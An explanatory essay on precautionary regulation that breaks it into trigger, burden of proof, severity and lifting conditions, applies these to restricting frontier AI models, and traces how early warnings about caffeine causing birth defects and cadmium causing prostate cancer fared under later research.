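# Restricting Frontier AI Before Harm Is Proved: Lessons from Caffeine and Cadmium

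## What does it mean to restrict something before harm is proved?

A precautionary policy lets an authority restrict a substance, product or technology on preliminary evidence that it may cause serious harm, without waiting for proof. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a study for the European Parliament, traces the idea to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle", in German air-pollution law of the 1970s. Treaty-makers took it up in the 1980s to protect the ozone layer and the North Sea, among other things, and almost every international environmental treaty since the early 1990s has included some form of it. The European Union wrote it into the Maastricht Treaty in 1992.

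Companies and governments now face the same kind of decision about artificial intelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before anyone has used such a model to cause harm, tests may suggest that it could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus or could break into a hospital's computers. Its developer can withhold the model because of these results or wait for stronger evidence. Waiting may let the harm happen, but withholding the model may deprive the public of a useful tool that was safe all along.

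Chemical regulators have faced this choice for much longer, and some of the warnings they heard turned out to be wrong. For example, early studies linked both caffeine and cadmium to serious harm, but later research overturned those findings in whole or in part.

### Four choices in one policy

The rule "Restrict it until somebody shows that it is safe" combines four decisions, and people who disagree about precaution often have different ones in mind. The trigger is the evidence sufficient to start a restriction. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence once the restriction has started, and whoever bears it loses if the question stays unsettled. Severity is how much the restriction takes away. The lifting condition is the evidence, or the date, at which the restriction ends.

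Suppose a company sells a red dye for soft drinks, and one study finds tumours in rats that ate a great deal of it. The food agency's policy is to act on a single positive animal study, so it puts a warning label on the drinks and reviews the label after two years. If the research is still unclear by then, the label stays.

The agency could change any one part of this policy and keep the rest. It could require two positive studies from separate laboratories before acting. It could take on the burden of proof itself, so that the label comes off if the research is still unclear at the two-year review. It could ban the dye instead of labelling it. Or it could drop the fixed date and hold the review when a larger rat study is complete, which might happen soon or not at all. Each change makes a different policy, and a person could sensibly support one and oppose another.

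These parts may not all be independent of one another. *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* (MacLeod, 2004) arranges versions of the principle along several scales, including how little evidence should count as a sign of harm, who must prove what, and how stringent the response should be. MacLeod agrees that stringency is separate from the other two, since it depends on cost, urgency and the size of the threat, but argues that the other two are linked. If scientists must call a substance harmful on slight evidence, anyone who thinks it harmless has to prove them wrong, so the burden of proof shifts even if nobody decided to shift it.

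That is not always right, because a verdict of "harmful" need not stand until someone rebuts it. The agency in the example can act on one rat study and still have to make its own case two years later, which combines a low trigger with a burden of proof that stays with the agency. The pairing MacLeod describes is common, but a government can avoid it by writing its review rules differently.

The economist Alan Randall proposed another link, which bears directly on policies that restrict first and test afterwards. In his general form of the principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports it, evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T calls for a remedy more potent than R, where all three quantities are adjustable. The more likely a remedy is to produce new evidence about the threat, the lower E and T may be. A restriction that comes with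 a research programme therefore needs less evidence to justify it than one that stops an activity without producing new evidence.

### From Rio to Wingspread

Official texts differ a good deal on these choices, sometimes within a few years. In 1987 ministers from the North Sea countries agreed that they might have to limit dangerous substances before they had "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link", which greatly lowered the evidence needed for action. They did not settle in either declaration who should do the research.

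The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Principle 15 requires less than it seems to. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, call it an argumentative principle, meaning that it rules out lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay but leaves the decision open. A government can still do nothing, without breaching Principle 15, because the measure costs too much or because the damage would be minor and easy to repair. People who want a restriction still have to argue for it.

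Six years later, the American Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) gathered 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. Their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any threat of harm to human health or the environment, without requiring that the harm be serious or the remedy cost-effective. It calls outright for precautionary measures and adds that the proponent of an activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". The organisers argued that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims with the hard task of showing what caused any damage.

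The added sentence is the stronger demand because it keeps restrictions in place when nobody knows whether something is harmful. Suppose no one ever runs another study of the dye. Under Rio, the agency may restrict it but has to justify doing so, and if its case is weak, the dye stays on sale. Under Wingspread, the company has to supply the missing evidence, and the dye stays restricted until it does. The evidence behind most early warnings stays poor for a long time, so the rule for unsettled questions can matter more in practice than the rule for settled ones.

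Restricting a product before harm is proved also changes who looks for evidence. A company whose product is presumed safe until somebody proves otherwise has a reason not to test it, since the results can only count against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises an argument by the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri that a company has every reason to find out whether its product is safe if it must show safety in order to sell.

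Writers often call Rio the weak version of the principle and Wingspread the strong one. Sandin and colleagues dislike these labels, because a rule about which arguments count is a different kind of rule from one about what to do. Some texts are also stronger than Wingspread. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature would stop any activity whose potential adverse effects are not fully understood, which, read literally, means nearly every activity.

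Critics also object that a shifted burden of proof cannot be met. *Understanding the Precautionary Principle and Its Threat to Human Welfare* (Burnett, 2009) cites several writers who hold that safety is a negative and that no one can prove a negative; one of them compares the demand to asking people to prove that they are not witches. The objection succeeds against a demand for certainty. But the burden of proof determines only who must produce evidence, not the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be for a claim to be accepted for the purpose of a decision. Makers of medicines cannot prove that a drug will never hurt anyone, but they bring drugs to market by meeting a lower standard. A shifted burden is demanding even with a reasonable standard, but it amounts to a permanent ban only if the standard is impossible to meet.

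Bourguignon reports that experts broadly agree the precautionary principle does not require any specific measure, whether a ban or a shift in the burden of proof, and that more authors treat the shift as a possible consequence of the principle than as a defining feature. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes the same position. According to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, consumers and their associations in the EU must in most cases show that a product on the market is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. For other products, an authority acting on precaution may require the producer to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case.

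Arcuri suggests sharing the burden, so that those who want a restriction must first bring some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the maker must supply information in return. A policy that restricts an AI model on early signs of danger, and then leaves the developer to show that the model is safe, is close to this. It places a heavier burden on the developer than Rio does, but a lighter one than the World Charter, because somebody has to produce a warning before the model is restricted. Sandin and colleagues looked for an authoritative text that demands action without any evidence of a hazard and found none.

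### When the warning is wrong

A false positive is a warning of harm that turns out to be wrong, and a false negative is a real harm that people missed or did not act on. Antivirus software sometimes blocks a harmless program and sometimes lets a malicious one through. If its makers set it to block programs on weaker evidence, it lets fewer malicious programs through but blocks more harmless ones. Better detection can reduce both errors, but at any given level of knowledge, reducing one means accepting more of the other.

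Scientists and regulators have reason to make that trade differently. Sandin and colleagues note that in pure science the false positive is usually the worse error, since other researchers will build on it. An official deciding about a chemical may do far more damage by mistaking a highly toxic substance for a harmless one. The scientist and the official can look at the same rat study, agree that there is perhaps one chance in five that the dye causes cancer, and still disagree about whether that is enough to act on. Their disagreement is about values, and Sandin and colleagues add that insisting on full scientific proof before doing anything is also a value judgment.

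Toxicologists routinely make this kind of choice. To set an acceptable dose for people, they divide the dose that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100. The division provides a margin of safety for what they don't know, and doesn't mean they have found humans to be 100 times more sensitive than rats. Similarly, an authority can restrict something on early evidence without believing it is dangerous, and can lift the restriction later without having been wrong about the facts.

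A failed finding should be distinguished from an unnecessary regulation. Many findings fail without any regulator having acted on them. A regulation can also remain justified after the finding that first drew attention to a substance fails. *Cadmium exposure and risk of prostate cancer* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2016) pooled 21 studies to examine whether cadmium causes prostate cancer, but doubts about that link do not make the metal safe for the kidneys. The European Environment Agency applies the term "false positive" to regulation itself, for cases where a government took precautionary action that later turned out to be unnecessary. More exactly, a regulatory false positive is a case in which an authority acted on a suspected risk that later evidence showed, with high confidence, not to exist. This excludes the many cases in which the risk was never confirmed or ruled out.

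Even a judgment that a suspected harm is a false alarm can be wrong. In 1995 the journalist Gary Taubes listed a number of suspected causes of disease as examples of what epidemiology could not establish. *Epidemiology beyond its limits* (2022) reviewed his list and found that health agencies now accept some of them as real.

The word "reversal" can mean either shifting the burden of proof onto the maker or overturning a scientific finding. Either can happen without the other. For example, a government can shift the burden of proof in response to a warning that later proves correct.

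Regulating can be reasonable even if the regulation turns out to have been unnecessary, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that never burns down. But regulation, like insurance, costs money. Mazur, in a book on telling true warnings from false alarms, notes that acting on a false alarm also frightens people needlessly and makes regulators lose some of the credibility they will need for the next warning.

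### The same choices for an AI model

For an AI model, the counterpart of the rat study is an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do. Developers and outside testers use evaluations to look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause grave harm if someone misused them or if nobody controlled them. One example is the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. A tester might point the model at a practice network with known weaknesses and see how far it gets. A tester might also give a laboratory problem to two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one with only a search engine and textbooks. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other resources.

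Tests can understate or overstate how dangerous a model is. Results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, and a half-hearted attempt can make a capable model look harmless. A model can also do well on a practice network that is much easier to break into than a real one, raising an alarm that later testing does not support.

Some AI companies have written their answers to the four choices into a safety framework, a published set of rules that ties capability thresholds to safeguards or limits on a model. The thresholds serve as triggers. The burden of proof is often harder to find. A framework may detail what the company will do when a model crosses a threshold but leave unclear what happens when the tests are ambiguous, which is the situation a burden of proof is meant to settle. Lifting conditions can also be unclear, since "when we have adequate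 safeguards" could require a particular test result or only someone's judgment that the safeguards are adequate.

Restrictions vary widely in severity. At the mild end, a developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block requests about pathogens, and everyone else uses the model as before. The developer can also limit access to customers it has vetted, delay the release, or withdraw a model already in use. At the severe end, the developer or a government can halt the training of the next model. An argument that rules out halting training may not apply to a filter at all, so we need to specify the restriction before we can usefully discuss whether to impose it.

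Most of these options disappear once a developer releases an open-weight model, so a warning that comes a week later is too late for them. Anyone can download the model's parameters, and although the developer can stop offering the file, it cannot recall the copies. Users can also strip out safeguards on their own machines.

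## What happened to the early evidence against caffeine?

Around 1980, researchers suspected caffeine of causing several diseases, but most of those suspicions did not last. One surgeon linked it to benign breast disease after interviewing a few women, without examining their breast tissue. *Reconsidering Caffeine* (Mrazik 2004), a Harvard law student's paper on US caffeine regulation, reports that better-designed studies found no association. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted on a different suspicion, that caffeine during pregnancy might cause birth defects.

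### The rats and the tube

Some evidence that caffeine could cause birth defects existed before the FDA ran its own experiment. Jacobson (1978), in *Caffeine's role in birth defects*, warned that three or four cups of coffee a day might threaten a fetus, and presented results from a rat test sponsored by the National Coffee Association. Thomas Collins, who led the FDA's team on birth defects in mammals, then tested caffeine on 305 pregnant rats. Time's *A warning to pregnant women* reported that the researchers force-fed the rats caffeine through a tube into the stomach.

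At the higher doses, some of the young had missing toes, a defect called ectrodactyly. Collins found no malformations at 40 milligrams of caffeine per kilogram of body weight a day. The breastbone was slow to harden at only 6 milligrams per kilogram, but this was a milder effect.

Mrazik puts a six-ounce cup of drip coffee at roughly 100 milligrams of caffeine. By a crude scaling on body weight alone, a 60-kilogram woman would have to drink 24 cups a day to reach the dose that caused no malformations in the rats, and more to reach a dose that did. Hardly anyone drinks that much, but the dose that delayed breastbone development works out to less than four cups a day, which plenty of people drink.

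The 24 cups are also less reassuring than they look. If the FDA had divided by 100, as toxicologists usually do, the acceptable dose for the same woman would have been a quarter of a cup. An official could therefore think coffee was very unlikely to cause missing fingers in babies and still conclude that caffeine lacked the safety margin expected of a food additive.

The beverage industry began objecting before the FDA released the study. According to The Battalion's *Caffeine linked to defects* (1980), industry officials argued that the effects appeared only with massive amounts of caffeine, and they were preparing their own studies.

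### Advice, a proposal and no ban

In the autumn of 1980 the FDA advised pregnant women to avoid foods and drugs containing caffeine, or to use them sparingly. *Caffeine and the fetus* (1981), written by doctors, was a little less strict. It recommended that pregnant women cut back on moderate or heavy use until more data came in, and that each patient decide for herself about light use.

In 1980 the FDA also proposed to remove caffeine in cola drinks from the list of ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS), where it had been since 1961. American law exempts GRAS ingredients from the approval process for food additives. The FDA also proposed to hold caffeine's use in food at current levels until researchers had done further studies. The rat study added to an existing case against caffeine's GRAS status. *Caffeine should not be GRAS says Select Committee* (1978) reports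 that a committee of experts had recommended ending that status, mainly because of caffeine's effects on the nervous system.

This proposal was milder than it sounds. Miles (1983), in *Biological effects of caffeine*, explains that the FDA would have listed added caffeine as an interim food additive for its present uses, because it had concluded that those uses would be safe for as long as the studies took. Every cola could have stayed on sale with the same recipe. The proposal covered only caffeine that manufacturers add, so whatever the FDA decided, it would not have changed the legal status of tea or of coffee, the drink at the centre of the public alarm.

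In 1987 the FDA changed direction and proposed to exempt caffeine in soft drinks, having found that a cap of 0.02 percent by weight would protect the public. That cap allows about 70 milligrams in a twelve-ounce can, more than the 50 or so that Mrazik gives as the usual content. By 2004 the agency had finalised neither this proposal nor the earlier one, and caffeine was still on the GRAS list. *Caffeine Case Study*, from the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a research body funded by food and drink companies, says that the FDA "reaffirmed" caffeine's status in 1987. Mrazik's account is more precise, because the FDA only made a proposal that year.

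The FDA had also considered a warning label like the one then required for saccharin, but never imposed it. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, complained about the lack of a label in a 1997 petition. CSPI (2002) later pointed out to the White House budget office that the FDA required a notice for pregnant women on caffeine tablets but not on coffee or soft drinks with similar amounts of caffeine.

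### Why the method of dosing mattered

People who drink four cups of coffee usually spread them over a day, whereas a rat dosed by tube gets the whole amount in seconds. Collins himself tested whether this made a difference in *Blood levels of caffeine and results of fetal examination after oral administration* (Collins, Walsh and colleagues, 1982). Pregnant rats received 80 milligrams per kilogram a day, some by tube and others in drinking water they could sip at will. Caffeine in the blood of the tube-fed rats peaked at an average of 63.1 micrograms per millilitre an hour after dosing. In the sipping rats the highest average was 5.7, about a tenth as much. Only the tube-fed rats had young with missing toes.

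The researchers had tagged the caffeine with radioactive carbon, and similar amounts of the tag ended up in the fetuses of both groups. So the peak level of caffeine, rather than the total amount that reached the fetus, probably explains the missing toes.

A larger experiment the next year strengthened the point. *A study of the teratogenic potential of caffeine ingested in drinking-water* (Collins, Welsh and colleagues, 1983) tested seven doses in rats that sipped caffeine throughout pregnancy, up to 204.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. Gross defects did not increase with dose. The researchers found two animals with missing or underdeveloped nails, both in the second-highest dose group, and no worse defects of that kind. Industry officials had said in 1980 that only massive amounts did harm. They were partly right, but the speed of intake also mattered. Rats that took caffeine slowly could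 take more than twice the dose that had caused missing toes in other rats' young.

A third experiment removed the remaining difference between the groups, the use of a tube for one and a bottle for the other. In *Effects of administering caffeine to pregnant rats*, Smith, McElhatton and Sullivan (1987) used a tube for all the rats. Some got 100 milligrams per kilogram at once, and others got the same total in four portions three hours apart. Missing digits occurred only after the single dose.

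In *Evaluation of the Reproductive and Developmental Risks of Caffeine*, Brent, Christian and Diener (2011) reviewed this work and concluded that caffeine causes malformations in animals only when it reaches about 60 micrograms per millilitre of blood plasma, and that nobody can reach that level through food and drink, even by consuming a lot.

Blood levels are a better basis than cups for comparing species, partly because rats clear caffeine much faster than pregnant women do. In Collins's pregnant rats, the blood level fell by half in 1.7 hours. Food Standards Australia New Zealand's *Safety assessment of caffeine* (2025) reports that this takes about 10 hours in women by the seventeenth week of pregnancy and up to 18 by the end. A comparison by body weight exaggerates the danger in one way, because it ignores that women sip caffeine gradually, and understates it in another, because it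 ignores how much longer caffeine stays in a pregnant woman's blood.

In the drinking-water study, the slower dosing eliminated the missing toes, but caffeine still reduced fetal growth and survival, at larger doses than before. Fetuses were lighter and shorter at 87 milligrams per kilogram and above, and more of them died at the two highest doses. Breastbone development was again delayed at every dose except the lowest, about 10 milligrams per kilogram, or six cups for our 60-kilogram woman. That delay may matter little, because when Collins let some of the pups live to six days old in a later experiment, they had almost caught up.

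### Looking for birth defects in people

While Collins was redoing the rat work, Linn, Schoenbaum and colleagues (1982), in *No Association between Coffee Consumption and Adverse Outcomes of Pregnancy*, studied interviews and medical records from 12,205 women. Coffee drinkers were no more likely to have babies with malformations. Women who drank four or more cups a day had more small babies and more early births, as did smokers, but the link with coffee disappeared once the researchers adjusted for smoking, other habits and medical history.

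This was good evidence that coffee was not causing birth defects on a large scale. It was weaker evidence about missing fingers in particular, because limb defects are rare and even 12,000 pregnancies include few of them. A more efficient way to study a rare defect is to start with affected babies and work backwards. No one seems to have done this for limb defects and caffeine until *Maternal Caffeine Consumption and Risk of Congenital Limb Deficiencies* (2012), more than thirty years after the FDA's warning. That paper reported no known earlier human study of the question.

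One study compared 844 babies who had limb deficiencies with 8,069 controls. Mothers who consumed at least 10 milligrams of caffeine a day had somewhat higher odds of having an affected baby than mothers who consumed less. For limb defects that occurred on their own, the odds were 1.4 to 1.7 times as high. But the odds did not rise with the amount of caffeine. A tenth of a cup of coffee was associated with about as much extra risk as three cups, whereas the harm from a poison normally increases with the dose. One plausible explanation is that women who avoid caffeine almost completely differ from other women in some way the researchers couldn't measure. *Maternal caffeine intake and risk of selected birth defects* reported similar small increases in several other malformations, which also did not grow with dose, and concluded that the pattern was not convincing evidence of harm.

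The specific claim made in 1980, that caffeine in ordinary amounts causes birth defects, has largely failed. Other laboratories could reproduce the rat result, but the rats were given caffeine in a way that people don't ordinarily consume it.

### Who paid for the answers

Companies had a strong reason to pay for research once caffeine's legal status was in doubt. ILSI was founded in 1978, and caffeine was the first health question it took up. By 1981 its caffeine programme had a budget of $1.2 million and was funding projects at universities in Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to ILSI, the scientists owned their results and were to publish them whatever they found. ILSI also says this research helped answer many of the FDA's questions.

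People who want to put the burden of proof on producers hope for roughly this outcome. The money came quickly from the companies that stood to lose. The FDA's proposal to shift the burden formally never took effect, but the prospect of it seems to have been enough.

It is less clear that industry money settled the matter. The experiments that did most to explain the missing toes came from Collins, the government scientist whose earlier results had started the alarm, and who is therefore hard to suspect of wanting caffeine to look safe. If the FDA had published its first study and left the rest to the manufacturers, someone might well have tried the drinking-water test anyway, but sceptics would have had more reason to doubt the result.

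Industry sponsorship can affect how people summarise a mixed literature, but it doesn't make a study wrong. The coffee association's own rat test had given Jacobson material for his warning in 1978. Brent and colleagues wrote their review after a request from ILSI's Caffeine Committee. They called the human studies of miscarriage inconsistent, but concluded that moderate or even high amounts of caffeine in food and drink do not increase the risk. Inconsistent studies can't support a conclusion that firm. Two years later a consultant, Ashley Roberts, presented the industry's approach at a workshop and cited their review for a dose that had no adverse effects on reproduction in animals, about 100 milligrams per kilogram a day. Roberts equated this to 40 to 80 cups of coffee, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Caffeine in Food and Dietary Supplements* (2014). In Collins's drinking-water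 study, fetuses were already smaller at 87 milligrams per kilogram a day.

Whoever carries the burden of proof tends to present the evidence in their own favour. An agency that shifts the burden therefore still needs its own scientists to check the work, and in this case they did much of it themselves.

### Miscarriage and low birth weight

Most of the remaining dispute is about whether caffeine makes miscarriage more likely or babies smaller. These questions are harder to settle than the one about birth defects, because the pregnancy itself affects how much coffee a woman drinks. Hormones in a healthy early pregnancy often cause nausea and a dislike of coffee. When a pregnancy is failing, hormone levels may be lower, so the woman feels less sick and keeps drinking coffee. Coffee drinking will then be associated with miscarriage even if it doesn't cause any.

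Brent and colleagues call this the "pregnancy signal" and criticize most miscarriage studies for ignoring it. In one study they describe, women with mild or moderate nausea had about a third of the odds of miscarrying that other women had, which suggests that the signal matters a great deal. After the researchers adjusted for nausea, women who took more than 500 milligrams of caffeine a day had 1.14 times the odds of the comparison group, with a plausible range of 0.79 to 1.66. That range is compatible with either no effect or a rather serious one.

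The evidence on birth weight is also mixed. Of 17 recent studies that Brent and colleagues examined, six found no effect and seven found reductions too small to matter clinically. But *Maternal caffeine intake during pregnancy*, a meta-analysis of such studies, found a higher risk of low birth weight even among women who took 50 to 149 milligrams a day, and the risk rose steadily with intake. The birth-defect studies lacked this dose-response pattern, but the meta-analysis could not rule out smoking or pregnancy symptoms as its cause.

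An experiment avoids this problem by changing what pregnant women drink and measuring the effect on their babies. A 2015 review by Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical trials, found that cutting caffeine by an average of 182 milligrams a day made no difference to birth weight or the rate of premature birth. This is the best reason to doubt that caffeine makes babies smaller, at least over the range of intakes tested, but it doesn't settle whether caffeine causes miscarriage.

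Regulators have mostly responded by setting limits. In 2015, the European Food Safety Authority advised pregnant women to consume no more than 200 milligrams of caffeine a day, about two small cups of coffee, because of possible effects on fetal growth. Food Standards Australia New Zealand arrived at the same number in 2025. It relied on a meta-analysis that linked caffeine to miscarriage, stillbirth, premature birth and low birth weight, and found no threshold below which the associations disappeared. The World Health Organization's limit is 300 milligrams.

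The American figure comes from a reassurance by the country's college of obstetricians that less than 200 milligrams of caffeine a day does not appear to be a major factor in miscarriage or premature birth. *Periconceptual Caffeine Intake and Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes* notes that many doctors have used this statement to recommend a limit of 200 milligrams a day.

If there is no threshold, 200 milligrams is a compromise rather than a safe dose, and some people want a stricter rule. CSPI told the committee drafting America's dietary guidelines that following the 200-milligram advice could increase the risk of bad outcomes, and asked for something like the FDA's old wording, which had urged women to avoid caffeine. A literature review, *The Fetal Effect of Maternal Caffeine Consumption During Pregnancy*, also reports harms well below 200 milligrams. Another review, *Maternal Caffeine Intake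 on Fetal and Childhood Outcomes*, describes that amount as generally safe but the findings as inconsistent. Almost all of the evidence for harm at low doses comes from observing women who chose their own intake, so the problem of the pregnancy signal applies to it too.

This makes the FDA's 1980 advice hard to classify. The warning about birth defects was very probably a false alarm, but the advice that pregnant women limit coffee is close to what regulators recommend now, for reasons that have little to do with the missing toes seen in rats.

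### What the warning cost

The advice was not binding and no product was withdrawn, so pregnant women could still buy coffee. In a small survey for CSPI's 1997 petition, 78 percent of women aged 18 to 44 knew that pregnant women should avoid caffeine or have it only sparingly. Sorscher (2016), in *Caffeine Use in Pregnancy*, reports that nearly 80 percent of expectant mothers cut down or stop, though by then they had heard similar advice from many other sources. Those who did gave up a pleasure and some alertness, and some must have had withdrawal headaches. The worry is harder to measure, but a woman who had drunk coffee before she knew she was pregnant could spend months afraid for her baby's hands.

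Companies had to pay for research and faced bad publicity, but some of them gained customers from the publicity. *Facts & Figures*, a newspaper item from the time, cites the FDA's advice and then immediately praises RC 100, a new caffeine-free cola. Other soft-drink makers also introduced caffeine-free colas in the early 1980s.

A ban on added caffeine would have forced manufacturers to reformulate most of the country's colas because of an experiment that looked much less alarming three years later, and they would have fought to have the ban lifted. The FDA's advice, by contrast, was so mild that no one had much reason to fight it, and the agency had named no date or result that would end it. It was still official policy in 1997, fourteen years after Collins published the drinking-water study.

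## What happened to the early evidence against cadmium?

Cadmium is a metal that manufacturers have used in batteries, pigments, plastics and coatings. Later studies mostly failed to confirm an early warning that it causes prostate cancer, much as happened with the 1980 warning about caffeine. Governments kept restricting cadmium anyway, because it damages the kidneys and bones and, according to the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), causes lung cancer.

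### Four cases in a battery factory

In 1965 C. L. Potts published *Cadmium proteinuria*, a paper on 74 men at a British battery works who had breathed cadmium oxide dust for at least ten years. The title refers to protein in the urine, a sign of kidney damage. Eight of the men had died, three of them from prostate cancer, and these deaths, rather than the kidney damage, led other researchers to investigate. Potts didn't say how many prostate cancer deaths to expect, so readers couldn't tell how unusual three was.

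Kipling and Waterhouse supplied that figure in 1967. According to IARC's 1993 review, they widened the group to 248 men with at least a year's exposure, counted the cancers up to 1966, and compared the total with regional rates. At those rates, the group would have had 0.58 cases of prostate cancer, but it had four, about seven times as many.

However, three of the four were the deaths Potts had already reported. Kipling and Waterhouse found one new case, and a group with 0.58 expected cases will have at least one by chance more than 40 percent of the time.

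The other three cases don't count because they are what first drew attention to the factory. They can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it requires cases that nobody knew about at the time. Suppose that cadmium has no effect on the prostate, and that doctors at 1,000 factories each monitor a group of this size. By chance alone, about three of the factories will have four or more cases. The doctors at the other 997 have nothing to report, so the journals print three papers, each accurately describing an excess that looks far too large to be luck. A statistician who recounts the same men at one of those factories will find the same excess, whether or not cadmium caused it.

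### Testing the hypothesis on new cases

In the 1980s Sorahan and Waterhouse expanded the study to 2,559 men who had worked at the factory for at least a month. Their 1985 paper counted prostate cancers registered between 1950 and 1980. The last column below gives the ratio of actual to expected cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the count.

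| Group | Cases | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 248 men in the 1967 report | 4 | 0.58 | 6.90 (1.86–17.66) |
| All 2,559 men | 15 | 11.0 | 1.36 (0.76–2.25) |
| 458 workers with high exposure | 8 | 1.99 | 4.02 (1.73–7.92) |
| The same workers, without the four cases from 1967 | 4 | 1.78 | 2.25 (0.60–5.75) |

The highly exposed workers had four new cases against 1.78 expected. Chance would produce at least that many about one time in ten, so the excess is not statistically significant by the usual convention. The total of eight cases looks like strong confirmation, since chance would produce that many only about once in a thousand tries, but it includes the four cases from 1967. The other men at the factory had slightly fewer cases than expected, which also seems to point to cadmium.

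The result doesn't refute the early evidence either, because the study was too small. So few cases were expected that the result would have been statistically significant only with six or more new ones. If high exposure to cadmium doubled the risk of prostate cancer, a study of this size would have missed the effect about six times out of seven.

For a while, data from an American factory seemed to support the British finding. In 1976 Lemen and colleagues reported four prostate cancer deaths against 1.15 expected among men at a plant that recovered cadmium from smelter waste. Thun and colleagues then followed the workers for five more years and added several hundred men with shorter employment. They found no further deaths from prostate cancer, and they dropped one of the original four because the man had not worked in cadmium production. That left three deaths among the long-serving men,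 against 1.41 expected.

The largest study covered almost 7,000 men at 17 other British plants. *Mortality of cadmium-exposed workers. A five-year update* (Kazantzis, Lam and Sullivan, 1988) found no excess of prostate cancer. By 1989, 37 men had died of it, against 49.5 expected. This offers limited reassurance because only 3 percent of the men had ever had high exposure, and that group had one death, with one expected. Oddly, at one of two British alloy plants, men who worked near the cadmium process had eight prostate cancer deaths against three expected, while men at both plants who worked with the metal itself had one against 1.58.

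### Is the prostate link dead or merely unproved?

Researchers disagreed about how to read this record. Elinder, Kjellström and colleagues (1985), in *Cancer mortality of cadmium workers*, noted that almost every study had found more deaths from lung and prostate cancer than expected, even where the excess was not significant. This is a reasonable argument, because if cadmium had no effect, about half the studies should have found fewer deaths than expected. But some studies covered the same workers, and the evidence included the original clusters. Verougstraete, Lison and Hotz (2003), in *Cadmium, lung and prostate cancer*, reviewed the later follow-ups and concluded that they did not confirm the link to prostate cancer.

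Two teams pooled the studies of workers in 2016, within three months of each other, and got different results. Song, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *Association Between Cd Exposure and Risk of Prostate Cancer*, put deaths at 1.66 times the expected number, with a range of 1.10 to 2.50. When they left out the 1967 report, the ratio fell to 1.30 (1.03 to 1.64). Chen and colleagues, who did not include that report, found no excess, with a ratio of 0.98 (0.75 to 1.26).

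Part of the difference comes from double counting. Song and colleagues pooled the 1967 report with a 1983 follow-up of the same British workforce, and used both a 1985 and a 1998 report on one Swedish battery factory. Chen and colleagues dropped reports that later ones had updated, so their estimate deserves more trust. Even the 1.30 probably gives too much weight to a few factories.

In the most recent pooling, *The Association Between Cadmium Exposure and Prostate Cancer* (2024), Firmani, Chiavarini and colleagues left out studies of deaths and combined 19 others, many of them on people who had never worked with cadmium. The overall ratio was 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45). They highlighted a stronger result for aggressive cancers, 1.50 (1.08 to 2.07), but it came from an older set of 11 studies. In the full set, the ratio for aggressive cancers was 1.23 (0.87 to 1.73), which is not significant.

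Firmani and colleagues also found statistically significantly less prostate cancer in men with more cadmium in their urine. Cadmium seems unlikely to protect the prostate. When researchers divide 19 studies by continent, type of sample, design and severity, a few of the divisions will look significant by chance, in either direction. The aggressive-cancer result could also be due to chance, and checking it would again require data from new patients.

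A sevenfold risk of prostate cancer for cadmium workers in general is no longer plausible, but a small increase is still possible, particularly in the most heavily exposed men, of whom there were never many. Chen and colleagues point out that job histories are a crude measure of exposure, and that men who die of lung cancer may not live long enough to develop prostate cancer. Some strains of rat also develop prostate tumours when given cadmium. IARC's *Cadmium and Cadmium Compounds* (2012) still lists a "positive association" with prostate cancer, though it describes the results as inconsistent.

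### Lung cancer and the arsenic problem

Researchers looking for prostate cancer in cadmium workers found an excess of lung cancer instead. In 1967, Kipling and Waterhouse had found an unremarkable five cases of lung cancer against 4.4 expected. Twenty years later, Sorahan found 110 lung cancer deaths in the enlarged workforce against 84.5 expected. Anyone relying on the 1967 figures would have worried about the prostate rather than the lungs. Similarly, at the 17 other British plants, Kazantzis and colleagues found no excess of prostate cancer but increasing signs of an excess of lung cancer.

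These excesses were modest, and the battery workers had also breathed nickel, which can cause lung cancer too. Their risk did not rise with the number of years they spent in the dustiest jobs. The American recovery plant provided better evidence because staff had measured cadmium in the air since 1943, which let researchers estimate each man's total exposure. Stayner and colleagues sorted the men into four groups and found that lung cancer deaths, from the lowest exposure to the highest, were 0.34, 1.63, 2.17 and 2.72 times the national rate. In 1993, chiefly because of lung cancer, IARC placed cadmium in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", a category based on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the risk.

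The American plant had smelted arsenic until 1925, and arsenic also causes lung cancer. The material coming into the plant was still about 7 percent arsenic in 1926 and 1927, falling to between 1 and 2 percent after 1940. Men who started early and stayed for decades would have taken in a lot of both arsenic and cadmium, so arsenic could have produced a pattern that seemed to be caused by cadmium.

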